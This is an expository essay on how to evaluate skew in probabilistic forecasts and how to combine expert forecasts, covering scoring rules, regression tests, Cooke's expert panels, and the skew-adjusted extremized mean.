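Suppose an economist forecasts inflation with a two-piece normal distribution, which joins the left half of one normal curve to the right half of a wider one. The Bank of England has used this shape since 1996 (Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir, 2010, *Predicting Inflation*). The economist's forecast has a mode of 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 point for the left half and 2 points for the right. Its mean is 2.80%, its overall standard deviation 1.54 points and its skewness coefficient 0.50. The table shows the average scores of this forecast and two symmetric alternatives if the skewed forecast is exactly right.

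| Forecast | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 1.824 | 0.862 |
| Normal, same mean and standard deviation | 1.849 | 0.866 |
| Normal, same standard deviation, centred on the mode | 1.984 | 0.962 |

Correct skew improves the log score by 0.025 and the CRPS by about 0.4%. If an analyst instead compared the skewed forecast with a version made symmetric around its mode, the CRPS improvement would be 10%, nearly all of it due to the difference in means.

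The gain on the log score can be estimated from the skewness coefficient and the kurtosis. *Cumulant Expansion of Mutual Information for Quantifying Leakage of a Protected Secret* (Rioul, Cheng and Guilley, 2021), a cryptography paper, derives an expansion whose leading terms are skewness²/12 + (kurtosis − 3)²/48. This gives 0.021 for the economist's forecast, a little below the exact figure. Since the gain depends on the square of the skewness, halving the skewness cuts the gain to about a quarter. Scores also vary so much between outcomes that, even with a skewness of 0.50, an analyst would need about 600 independent outcomes for an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% significance level, that the skewed forecast has the better log score.

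The CRPS and the log score can disagree about which of two forecasts is better when neither is exactly right. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, showed that the CRPS gives a better score to a forecast with half the correct standard deviation than to one with double. The log score does the opposite for normal forecasts and many others. On right-skewed forecasts of Covid deaths, the log score also gave a better result to a forecast that was too low than to one that was too high by the same amount, while the CRPS scored them equally. It therefore seems wise to report both scores and to be suspicious of any benefit from skew that appears in only one.

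### Regressing the miss on the stated skew

Many institutions publish a mode as their central forecast, together with a mean that lies above or below it. If the skew is informative, outcomes should tend to exceed the mode when the mean is above it and fall short when the mean is below it. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld (2011), in *Evaluating macroeconomic risk forecasts*, test this with the regression

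(outcome − mode)/σ = a + b × (mean − mode)/σ + error,

where σ is the forecast's standard deviation. Dividing by σ puts calm and volatile periods on the same scale.

One of Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir's statistical forecasts, for US inflation in the first quarter of 2008, illustrates the regression's inputs. It had a mode of 1.90% and a long upper tail, which put its mean at about 4.04%. Inflation turned out to be 4.66%. Before dividing by σ, the stated gap (mean minus mode) was therefore about 2.14 points, and the miss (outcome minus mode) was 2.76 points.

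A slope b of 1 means the stated gaps are right on average, and a slope of 0 means they don't predict the misses. At 0.5, the direction is right but the gaps are twice as large as they should be. A negative slope means outcomes tend to land on the side opposite the stated skew. If the central forecast is a mean, the slope is b − 1, because the miss from the mean equals the miss from the mode minus the gap. Correct skew then gives a slope of 0, and adjusting the mean too little gives a positive slope.

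The right-hand variable, the gap divided by σ, is called the Pearson mode skewness. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld compared it with the more familiar skewness coefficient. The test for that coefficient replaces the miss with the cubed distance of the outcome from the mean. In their simulations, the forecaster always stated the skew of the economist's distribution above, while the true distribution ranged from symmetric to strongly skewed. With 20 outcomes, the cubed version rejected the stated skew about 15% of the time, whether or not that skew was correct. The mode version rejected a correct skew about 5% of the time, as it should. When the true distribution was symmetric, it rejected the stated skew about 60% of the time with 20 outcomes and about 90% with 40. The cubed version still performed poorly with 1,000 outcomes.

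Cubing makes the test depend on a few extreme outcomes. For normal data, the cube of a standardised miss has a variance of 15, compared with 1 for the miss itself, but the signal is about the same size in both versions of the test (0.50 and 0.52 in the simulations). The cubed version therefore needs roughly 15 times as many outcomes to reach the same precision.

If every mode is too high by the same number of standard deviations, the intercept a changes but the slope b does not. A joint test of a = 0 and b = 1 could then reject a correct skew, so Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld recommend focusing on the slope when the modes may be biased. An error in the standard deviation σ does affect the slope. In one simulation, overstating σ by 30% reduced the estimated slope from 1 to 0.77.

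Estimating the slope requires the stated skew to vary. If a forecaster always puts the mean half a standard deviation above the mode, and outcomes exceed the mode by that much on average, the forecaster may have judged the skew correctly or may have set every mode too low. This is a particular problem for forecasts of dates, because nearly all of them are skewed to the right.

Even a slope of 1 doesn't show that the distribution has the right shape. Suppose inflation is normally distributed around the forecaster's mean, which changes over time. The stated modes are then wrong and the true tails are symmetric, yet the slope is still 1. The regression tests whether the gap between mode and mean helps predict the average outcome, but the long tail needs a separate check.

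Regressing outcomes directly on the mean forecasts hardly tests the skew. In the Bank of England's forecasts of current-quarter inflation, the variance of the mode was over 200 times that of the gap between the mean and the mode. Even if the stated gaps had carried no information, the published mean could have had a correlation above 0.997 with the ideal mean.

### Where outcomes fall in the forecast

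The probability integral transform (PIT) is the percentile of a forecast at which the outcome falls. It was used earlier to show that linear pools are too wide. Unlike scores, which rank forecasts against one another, the PIT can show what is wrong with a single series of forecasts. A histogram of the percentiles is flat if the forecasts are calibrated, U-shaped if they are too narrow and humped if they are too wide. In the 2008 example, the outcome fell at about the 66th percentile, well within the forecast's expected range.

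A forecast that leaves out skew makes the histogram lopsided, but so does one with a misplaced centre. The table compares two faulty forecasts, both normal distributions. The forecast without skew is the symmetric version of the economist's forecast, with the correct mean and standard deviation. The low forecast has the correct symmetric shape, but its centre is 0.12 standard deviations too low.

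| Share of outcomes | Calibrated forecast | Forecast without skew | Low forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5th percentile | 5% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Above the median | 50% | 46.0% | 54.8% |
| Above the 95th percentile | 5% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

Both forecasts have the same excess of outcomes in the upper tail and too few in the lower tail. Someone who looked only at the tails could easily conclude that the low forecast needed more right skew, when it only needed to move up. The middle of the distribution distinguishes them, since most outcomes fall below the median of the forecast without skew and above the median of the low one. But in a sample of 30, about 14 outcomes would fall above the median of the forecast without skew and about 16 above the median of the low one, and chance typically moves these counts by about three.

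One remedy is to shift every forecast by the average past difference between the outcome and the forecast mean, then recalculate the percentiles. This removes a constant error in the centre, but not one that changes over time, such as when forecasters underestimate inflation throughout a boom and overestimate it afterwards.

### How many outcomes a test needs

The simplest check on skew is to calculate the skewness coefficient of the forecasters' misses, ignoring the skew they stated. For normal data, its standard error is about √(6/n), where n is the number of independent outcomes. The Jarque–Bera test of whether data are normal uses this standard error. *Non-Gaussian work statistics at finite-time driving* (Zawadzki, Kiely and colleagues, 2022) connects the test with the skewness²/12 formula for the log-score gain. With 30 outcomes the standard error is 0.45, so even a true skewness of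 0.50 would usually be indistinguishable from zero. Detecting it at the 5% level with 80% probability takes about 190 outcomes. The check can also miss skew that changes direction, because upward and downward risks may cancel out in the pooled misses.

The mode regression uses the changes in direction, and its power depends on how much the stated gap varies. The standard error of the slope is approximately the standard deviation of the regression error, divided by the standard deviation of the gap and by √n. A two-sided test at the 5% level requires an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of getting one, the true slope has to be 0.84 standard errors further away, or 2.8 in total. If the gap varies by 0.2 of the error's standard deviation and the true slope is 1, then

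n = (2.8/0.2)² = 196.

If the gap varies by only 0.1, the number of outcomes needed rises to 784. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld's simulations agree with this formula. They drew the Pearson mode skewness uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, so its standard deviation was 0.29 and the formula requires 94 outcomes. The test detected informative skew 81% of the time with 100 simulated outcomes, but only 32% of the time with 30. When the skew was uninformative, the test rejected a slope of 1 in only 31% of samples of 30. A small study may therefore be unable to reject either hypothesis, so its failure to find information in the skew is weak evidence that there is none.

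The test is even weaker when institutions publish only the direction of the risk. When Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld reduced both the forecasts and the misses to "up" or "down", the power with 30 outcomes fell from 32% to 13%. In a sample of that size, even forecasters who knew the skew perfectly could quite easily get the direction wrong more often than right.

These numbers assume independent outcomes, but the errors of quarterly forecasts made two years ahead are correlated, because consecutive forecasts share seven of the eight quarters of news that determine their errors. If each quarter's news matters equally and is independent of the rest, the correlation is 7/8 between consecutive errors, 6/8 between errors two quarters apart, and so on. Twenty years of such forecasts, 80 in all, then give about as precise an estimate of the average error as 10 independent forecasts would.

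For the slope, the loss also depends on how long each stated skew persists. If the gap changed at random every quarter, the overlap would cause little loss. If the gap has a correlation of 0.8 from one quarter to the next, fading steadily after that, the 80 forecasts are worth about 17 independent ones, and collecting the equivalent of 196 independent outcomes would take nearly 240 years. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld suggest Newey–West standard errors, which allow for the correlation between misses. These keep an analyst from overstating the evidence but can't add to it. Pooling several horizons or countries helps, though by less than the number of forecasts suggests, because one recession can cause misses in all of them.

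Better measurement can also raise power. Holzmann and Klar (2022), in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, simulated 1,000 daily forecasts of financial volatility and compared the correct model with a cruder one. The test statistic was 0.79, far from significant, when they judged the forecasts by squared daily returns, and 3.98 when they used returns measured every five minutes. Their theory extends to forecasts of the third moment. But a forecast of annual inflation or of the date of an invention has only one outcome, with nothing comparable to five-minute returns.

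### Thresholds and consequences

Forecasting tournaments mostly ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether inflation will exceed 4%. They usually score the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The CRPS is the sum of these scores over every possible threshold, so a single yes-or-no question tests the forecast at only one threshold.

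The probability of inflation above 4% may reveal very little about skew. The economist's skewed forecast puts it at 21.2%, and a normal forecast with the same mean and standard deviation puts it at 21.7%. No realistic number of outcomes would separate the two. Yet the expected excess over 4%, counting lower inflation as zero excess, is 0.22 points under the skewed forecast, about 16% more than the 0.19 under the normal one. Someone whose losses grow with each point above 4% would care about the expected excess.

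Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, has made this distinction the basis of a broader attack on forecasting tournaments. For a quantity X, let P(K) be the probability that X exceeds a threshold K, and G(K) the contribution of outcomes above K to the mean of X. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write the relation as

G(K) = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

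A question about K gives only the first term, while the second depends on the whole tail beyond K. Taleb (2019) showed in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* that the second term becomes negligible at high thresholds if the tail is thin, as in a normal distribution. With a fat tail, where P(K) falls in proportion to K^−α and α is above 1, the ratio of G(K) to the first term approaches α/(α − 1). If α is 1.15, which Taleb uses in one example, the threshold question misses about 87% of the expected harm.

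Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, called the use of forecasting tournaments to assess tail risks a "masquerade". They were criticizing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in past tournaments. They accepted that the Brier score suits yes-or-no events but denied that it suits the underlying quantities, such as the number of deaths in a pandemic.

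Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the tournaments were never meant to measure tails. The US intelligence community had sponsored them to improve analysts' judgements about events that would soon be settled, and had chosen questions with likely probabilities between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and colleagues conceded that nobody knew how far the methods would help with much rarer events, and that tail risks call for continuous distributions and different scores, such as the log score. They also argued that Taleb's side accepts that some alarms are frivolous, and that nobody can dismiss an alarm without at least implicitly judging its probability.

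In their 2023 reply, Taleb and colleagues added that greater skew can reduce P(K) while increasing G(K), as in the inflation example. They also showed that a small error in a tail probability can correspond to a very large error in the size of the event.

Taleb's side is right that a good record on threshold questions does not show that a forecaster's tail is accurate. The questions can still help test the tail if they cover several thresholds. Each threshold fills in another part of the integral in the same formula, up to the highest threshold at which events happen often enough to score.

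Beyond that point, changing the score does not solve the problem. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that any proper score can fail to detect arbitrarily large differences in tail behaviour, including the log score that Tetlock and colleagues proposed. For example, if an analyst mixed a fat-tailed forecast into a thin-tailed one with a weight of one in a million, the fat tail would dominate the most extreme outcomes, but the expected score would hardly change. Forecasters have to support that part of a forecast with knowledge of how the extreme outcomes would arise.

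## Using each expert's own distribution to improve the combined estimate

An analyst who needs only a single number could ask experts for their best guesses and average them, without collecting whole distributions. The best evidence on whether this reduces accuracy comes from panels that the mathematician Roger Cooke and others have run on subjects such as volcanoes, sea level and food-borne disease. Each expert on these panels also answers calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.

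### Medians of distributions and averages of medians

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions. The experts gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity. For one question, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their linear pool was close to 200.

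Cooke and colleagues compared the average of the experts' medians with the medians of two linear pools, one that weighted all experts equally and one that gave more weight to experts who had done well on the calibration questions. Because the questions had different units, they divided one method's absolute error by another's on each question and took the geometric mean of the ratios, so that a few huge values couldn't dominate. They left out ten questions on which the performance-weighted prediction was exactly right, because the ratio would have been infinite.

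On the other 570 questions, the average of the medians had 1.46 times the error of the equally weighted pool and 1.65 times the error of the performance-weighted pool. Cooke and colleagues call these improvements of 46% and 65%, but the equivalent reductions in error are 32% and 39%. If each study counts equally, however many questions it had, the ratios fall slightly to 1.41 and 1.60.

The performance weights depend on how well an expert's percentiles matched the answers. Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, describes the calculation. The three percentiles divide the possible values into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. If N is the number of questions, sᵢ the share of true values that fell in range i and pᵢ the share that should have, the test statistic is

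2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

An expert's statistical accuracy is the probability of getting a statistic at least this large if the expert's percentiles are right. With ten questions, an expert whose ranges contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values scores 0.83. An expert whose ranges contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores only 0.002, because six true values fell outside intervals that should have contained about nine of the ten. The analyst weights each expert by this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the expert's distributions are, and can drop experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off. Narrowness matters much less than accuracy. Halving the width of an expert's intervals roughly doubles the weight, but the two accuracy scores above differ by a factor of about 460.

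### What one extreme estimate does to an average

Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, reports the same comparison using the average error as a multiple of the true value. This was 1,472 for the average of the medians, 3.8 for the equally weighted pool and 2.2 for the performance-weighted pool. An underestimate of a positive quantity can't miss by more than the quantity itself, so errors as large as 1,472 times the true value must come from overestimates. The errors have a fat tail, so a few very large ones dominate the average.

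Suppose the true value is 100 and five experts give medians of 80, 90, 110, 120 and 10,000. The fifth may have misread the units. Suppose also that each expert's distribution is normal on a logarithmic scale, with its 5th percentile at half the median and its 95th at twice the median.

| Combined estimate | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five medians | 2,080 | 1,980 |
| Median of the equally weighted linear pool | 114 | 14 |
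| Median of the five medians | 110 | 10 |

Picking one of the five at random gives an expected error of 1,992, so averaging hardly helps. Cooke found the same in the real panels, where the averaged medians were only slightly better than a randomly chosen expert. The fifth expert's distribution gets only a fifth of the weight in the linear pool, which limits its effect on the pool's median. The median would be 99 instead of 114 without that expert, and it would still be 114 if the fifth estimate were ten million. The pool's mean is the average of the experts' means, so one extreme estimate can still change it greatly.

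Adding experts can make an average of point estimates worse if the distribution of their errors has a fat enough tail. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x falls in proportion to 1/√x. The largest error among ten experts is then typically about 100 times as large as a single expert's error. Averaging divides it by ten, which still leaves an error ten times as large as one expert's. With thinner tails, such as those of the normal distribution, independent errors largely cancel and the average improves as the panel grows.

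Cooke looked for this effect in 40 panels with at least ten experts each, which supplied 10,189 forecasts. The average error did not stabilize as he added forecasts, and larger panels had slightly larger errors. The averaged medians missed by about 23,200 times the true value on average in these panels, compared with 1,472 times in the 49 studies, which include 22 smaller panels. Cooke takes this as a sign that larger panels are a disadvantage. But the panels answered different questions, and in one case the averaged forecast missed a tiny true value by eight orders of magnitude. A single forecast that is too high by a factor of ten million adds about 17,000 to an average over the 586 questions. A more convincing test would be to remove experts at random from the same panel and see whether the error on the same questions falls.

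Cooke reports the opposite pattern for distributions. Experts in larger panels had higher statistical accuracy on average. This is also weak evidence, because adding a person to a panel doesn't change the other members' scores. Larger panels may have had better experts or easier questions. The stronger argument for adding experts to a linear pool is that each extreme expert then controls a smaller share of the probability.

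The review *Forecasting* (2020) says that diversity among forecasters helps an average of point forecasts but can harm an average of probabilities, which is nearly the reverse of Cooke's advice. The difference probably comes from the kind of question. Inflation forecasts rarely differ by a factor of a hundred, so their errors tend to cancel, and the main drawback of diversity is that it makes the linear pool too wide. By contrast, estimates of volcanic eruptions or infection risks can differ by several orders of magnitude.

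In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) concludes that analysts should not combine point estimates by any method. This seems too strong, because the median of the five medians did better than the linear pool in the example above. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi didn't include the median of medians in their comparison, so some of the pool's advantage in their data may come from taking a median instead of an average.

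In *Combining an Odd (vs. an Even) Number of Forecasts with Fat-Tailed Forecast Error* (2026), Robert Bordley also defends point estimates in some cases, provided they come with margins of error. He studied forecasts whose errors follow the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has very fat tails. If two such forecasts each have a 50% chance of being within one unit of the truth and their centres are four units apart, their product has two separate peaks, so a single number would be misleading. If a third forecast lies midway between them, the product has one peak, and an estimate with a margin of error describes it reasonably well.

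### How much of the gain comes from skew

A linear pool can also beat an average of medians because it accounts for how uncertain each expert is. Suppose two experts give normal forecasts, one with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, the other with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 200. The average of their medians is 200, but the median of their linear pool is about 110, which is much closer to the more confident expert's forecast even though neither forecast is skewed.

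Skew can move the pool's median too. Two experts might have medians of 100 and 300 and 90% intervals that are each 200 wide. If the intervals are symmetric, running from 0 to 200 and from 200 to 400, the pool's median is 200. If they instead run from 50 to 250 and from 250 to 450, the pool's median is 250. The experts' medians and interval widths are the same in both cases, so skew accounts for the whole difference.

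The 46% improvement that Cooke and colleagues found could therefore come from resistance to extreme estimates, differences in confidence, skew or a mixture of these. To isolate the skew, an analyst could make each interval symmetric around its median without changing its width, ideally on a logarithmic scale as well, and measure how much worse the pool's median became. Cooke has published the panel data, but his comparisons do not include this one.

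The data allow a rough separation of the effects of distributions and performance weights. In a draft of the same paper, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) reported an improvement of 43% from weighting the experts' medians by performance, 29% from using equally weighted distributions and 58% from doing both. Because the gains overlap, switching to distributions reduced the error by only about another 10% once the medians had performance weights. In the final paper, distributions account for more of the total improvement, and adding performance weights to them reduces the error by about 12%.

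Even that 12% may be too high, because Cooke and colleagues calculated the performance weights from the same questions on which they measured the errors. Equal weights don't have this problem because they don't depend on the answers. In a separate test, Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from 80% of each panel's calibration questions and scored the pools on the rest. Performance weighting had the better combined score for accuracy and narrowness in 42 of the 49 studies. Its advantage came from narrower distributions, since its average statistical accuracy was lower than that of equal weighting (0.43 versus 0.54). The test did not measure how far the medians were from the truth.

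Earlier checks had given mixed results. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Clemen (2008) found that performance weighting gave more informative but less well-calibrated distributions than equal weighting, while Lin and Cheng (2009) found that the two performed about equally well.

Some experts seem to be persistently better than others. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times for every panel. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average accuracy would exceed that of 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimated that luck could explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the panels.

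Skew matters more directly when a decision depends on the mean, as with the expected cost of a disaster. Keefer and Bodily (1983) tested several ways of approximating a distribution from three points. The common PERT and triangular formulas did badly, and an extension of earlier work by Pearson and Tukey did much better. Its estimate of the mean is

0.185 × 5th percentile + 0.63 × median + 0.185 × 95th percentile.

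This estimate of the mean equals the median plus 0.185 × (95th percentile + 5th percentile − 2 × median), so the adjustment to the median is proportional to the numerator of quantile skewness. An expert with percentiles of 50, 100 and 250 has an estimated mean of 118.5. Calculating the mean this way may be better than asking the expert for it. *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* (Song, Wang and Kong, 2026) cites experiments in which people who saw highly skewed samples estimated the median fairly well but placed the mean too close to the median.

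### When "most likely" estimates share a bias

The economist Cem Peker and three colleagues are studying how to combine three-point estimates (low, most likely and high). Their paper, *Using prediction interval skewness to improve forecast accuracy*, was still in progress in November 2026. In their model, each forecaster observes an unbiased signal about the quantity and reports the three values. The average of the most likely values then tends to be too high for small quantities and too low for large ones. Forecasts from their experiments fit this pattern, and the researchers are exploring corrections based on the skew of the three values.

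Such a bias can arise when all the forecasters share a starting belief. Suppose 20 people each draw ten balls from a large urn and estimate the percentage that are red. Before drawing, they all think 50% is the most likely figure, about as firmly as if they had already seen two red balls and two of another colour. If 10% of the balls are red, the average person draws one red ball. Adding the four imaginary balls makes three red out of 14, so the most likely value becomes 21%. If 90% are red, it becomes 79%. Adding more people doesn't remove the error, because the same starting belief pulls all their estimates towards 50%.

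The skew of the experts' ranges shows the direction of the error. Someone who has drawn one red ball has a 5th percentile of about 10% and a 95th percentile of 44%, with the 95th about twice as far from the most likely value as the 5th. When 90% of the balls are red, the typical range is skewed left by the same amount. A correction could therefore lower the average when most ranges are skewed right and raise it when most are skewed left. The size of the correction would be estimated from earlier questions.

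This moves the estimate away from the long tail, whereas Keefer and Bodily's formula for the mean moves it towards the tail. Both can be right. A single person who has drawn one red ball should have a mean of 25%, above the most likely value. But together the 20 people have drawn about 20 red balls out of 200, and someone who saw all the draws and counted the starting belief only once would put the most likely value at about 11%. If all 20 had watched the same ten draws, there would be no extra evidence and no reason to lower the estimate. The right correction depends on how much of the forecasters' information is independent, which can't be determined from their ranges. The linear pool doesn't solve the problem either, because its mean is also about 25%.

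*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) deals with the same problem without using skew. When forecasters each have part of the relevant information, a weighted average of their forecasts varies too little from question to question. The paper corrects this by extremizing the average, which means moving it further from the value expected before anyone had evidence. In the urn example, multiplying the average's distance from 50% by 1.4 gives the correct figures of 10% and 90%. But many quantities have no obvious starting value like 50%, and for those, skew might at least show which way to move the average.

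Song and colleagues recommend moving the estimate in the opposite direction. They looked for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss, relative to someone who knows all the experts' evidence and how it is related. For a quantity with known limits, their rule moves the average of n experts' medians towards the midpoint of the possible range, giving the average a weight of only 1/n and the midpoint the rest. If 20 experts' medians average 20% on a scale from 0% to 100%, the combined estimate is 48.5%. The rule protects against the most misleading combination of evidence, but it would be a poor choice for an analyst whose past questions show the bias that Peker describes.

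### Overconfident tails

All these uses of skew rely on the outer values of experts' ranges, which are often badly wrong. Only 140 of the 530 experts in Cooke's data passed a test of statistical accuracy at the 5% level.

Combining the experts' distributions in a linear pool offsets some of their overconfidence because the pool is wider. Park and Budescu (2023), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, also combined several people's intervals for this purpose. Cooke's equally weighted pools had an average accuracy of 0.54, close to the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average. However, for a panel with ten calibration questions, each test used only two, too few to reveal most errors.

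Overconfidence also distorts the size of the skew more than its direction. If the expert with percentiles of 50, 100 and 250 should have given a range twice as wide, the correct percentiles would be 0, 100 and 400. The quantile skewness is 0.5 in both cases, but the estimated mean rises from 118.5 to 137. An analyst who knows from past questions how overconfident the experts are can correct for this, as long as their ranges are too narrow by the same factor on both sides.

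Skew is harder to correct when it had little to do with risk. Remus, Griggs and O'Connor studied people's forecasts of time series in *The asymmetry of judgemental confidence intervals in time series forecasting* (2001). Most people gave asymmetric intervals, many of them grossly so. The direction and size of the asymmetry depended heavily on where the forecast lay relative to the last observed value. Some of the skew may therefore have come from anchoring on that value, and widening such an interval would only enlarge the error.

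## Skew across probabilities as a sign of an informed minority

For a yes-or-no event, the only skew that can add information beyond the mean is skew across forecasters. If most of a crowd puts an event at about 15% and a few people put it at 90%, those few may know something the others don't. Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a formula in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* and found that it improved forecasts in two large data sets. Their formula builds on extremizing, which for probabilities usually means moving the average away from 50%.

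### Why an average of probabilities is too cautious

As with the draws from the urn, averaging doesn't add up independent evidence. Suppose five people start out thinking an event has a 50% chance. Each then finds an independent piece of evidence that favours the event by three to two, and says 60%. The average is also 60%, but someone who had seen all five pieces would multiply the odds, get 1.5⁵ or about 7.6 to 1, and say 88%.

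Satopää and Ungar (2015) proved a general version of this result: a weighted average of differing forecasts is never the best forecast, because no set of information would justify it. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) adds that the mean is also too cautious because of random error near the ends of the scale. If the evidence justifies 99%, an error can raise someone's forecast by at most one point but can lower it by many, so errors pull the mean towards 50%. The median avoids this second problem if errors are equally likely in both directions, but it still has the first.

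Baron and colleagues corrected for both with the transformation

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

which multiplies the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by a. With a = 2.5, an average of 60% becomes 73%. In the example above, the right value of a is 5 if the five pieces of evidence are independent and 1 if they are all the same piece, so it depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

They looked for the best a on 80 questions from the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a research team in the forecasting tournaments that US intelligence sponsored from 2011 to 2015. For people who rated themselves as more expert on a question, the best value for the mean was 2.43, which improved the Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148. For the less expert, it was 3.08, which improved the score from 0.196 to 0.139. The higher value for the less expert fits the theory, since people who know less have more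 to gain from others' information. The medians needed less extremizing, with best values of 1.78 for the more expert and 2.34 for the less expert.

These gains are somewhat overstated, because Baron and colleagues chose the extremizing parameter *a* using the same questions they scored. They also left out one question that seemed misleading, on which the mean forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing makes such a forecast worse, and signs of an informed minority might help identify it.

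### The skew-adjusted extremized mean

Ordinary extremizing uses only the mean, so it gives the same answer for 100 people who all say 30% as for a crowd in which 80 say 15% and 20 say 90%. Powell and colleagues treat the crowd as a mixture of a majority and a minority whose typical forecasts are far apart compared with the spread within each group. They don't model exactly which evidence the two groups share. They conjecture that information is "lumpy", meaning that a decisive fact or insight may be hard to come by, and the few people who have it make forecasts far from everyone else's.

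Let w be the minority's share of the crowd, μ₁ and μ₂ the mean forecasts of the majority and the minority, and σ₁ the standard deviation within the majority. If the minority is small and far from the majority, the skewness coefficient of all the forecasts is approximately

w × ((μ₂ − μ₁)/σ₁)³.

A positive skew therefore means that the minority thinks the event more likely than the majority does, and a negative skew means the reverse. Taking the cube root gives a quantity proportional to the distance between the groups, which Powell and colleagues add to the extremizing formula:

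logit(P) = a + b × logit(μ) + c × ∛s.

Here P is the combined probability, logit(x) is the log odds of x, and μ is the mean of everyone's forecasts. The excess skewness, s, is the skewness coefficient minus the amount that the limits of the probability scale would be expected to cause. When the mean is 10%, for example, forecasts can be up to 90 points above it but only 10 points below, so some right skew is normal. Powell and colleagues take the normal amount to be the skewness of a beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, σ:

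2σ(1 − 2μ) / (μ(1 − μ) + σ²).

The remaining parameters come from a logistic regression on past questions, which finds the values that make the actual outcomes most probable. The intercept, a, corrects for crowds whose forecasts are generally too high or too low. The slope, b, sets the strength of the extremizing. The coefficient c is positive if outcomes have tended to favour the minority's side and negative if they have tended to go against it. If c is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary extremizing. The formula assumes that minorities will be about as reliable in future as they were in the past, not that they are well informed.

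### A worked example

Suppose ten people give an event probabilities of 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 15%, 20%, 20%, 25%, 90% and 90%. The mean is 30%, the standard deviation is 30.5 points and the skewness is 1.38. A beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a skewness of 0.81, so the excess is 0.58 and its cube root is 0.83.

On the Good Judgment data, Powell and colleagues estimated a = −0.162, b = 4.878 and c = 3.080. The log odds of 30% are −0.847, so

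logit(P) = −0.162 + 4.878 × (−0.847) + 3.080 × 0.83 = −1.73,

which is a probability of 15%. Without the skew term, the estimates were a = −0.415 and b = 3.442, and the combined probability is only 3.5%.

The second row of the table shows what happens if the first eight people each raise their forecast by 20 points.

| Forecasts | Plain mean | Extremized mean | Skew-adjusted extremized mean |
|---|---|---|---|
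| Eight between 5% and 25%, two at 90% | 30% | 3.5% | 15% |
| Eight between 25% and 45%, two at 90% | 46% | 28% | 91% |

In the second case, ordinary extremizing moves the forecast away from the two dissenters, while the skew adjustment moves it past them, to a higher probability than any of the ten people gave. Ten people are too few for the skew adjustment, which Powell and colleagues suggest using only with at least 30 past questions and 30 forecasts per question. However, a crowd of 100 with ten people at each of these values would give the same results.

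The coefficients also don't generalize well across types of question. With the coefficients estimated on general-knowledge questions (a = −1.780, b = 4.376 and c = 1.706), the combined probability in the first case falls from 15% to 1.7%.

### Tests on geopolitics and general knowledge

Powell and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions. The first had 462 geopolitical questions from the Good Judgment Project, with about 500 forecasters each on average. Around 20% of the events happened. The second came from *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020), a study in which people recruited online were asked whether 500 school-science statements were true. Half of the statements were true, and each had about 100 forecasts.

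Powell and colleagues scored the forecasts out of sample. They divided each set of questions into ten parts, estimated the coefficients on nine and scored the forecasts on the tenth, repeating this until every part had served as the test. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

| Method | Geopolitics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
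| Plain mean | 0.098 | 0.171 |
| Mean of the central 20% of forecasts | 0.084 | 0.171 |
| Share of forecasters above 50% | 0.080 | 0.179 |
| Mean of the most tightly clustered forecasts | 0.073 | 0.131 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.063 | 0.135 |
| Extremized mean | 0.061 | 0.107 |
| Mean of the five best past forecasters | 0.054 | 0.107 |
| Skew-adjusted extremized mean | 0.046 | 0.098 |

The fair comparison for the skew-adjusted mean is the extremized mean, which differs only in leaving out the skew. Adding the skew reduced the Brier score by about 25% for geopolitics and 8% for general knowledge. The skew-adjusted mean also beat the average forecast of the five people with the best records, even though it doesn't use individuals' past accuracy.

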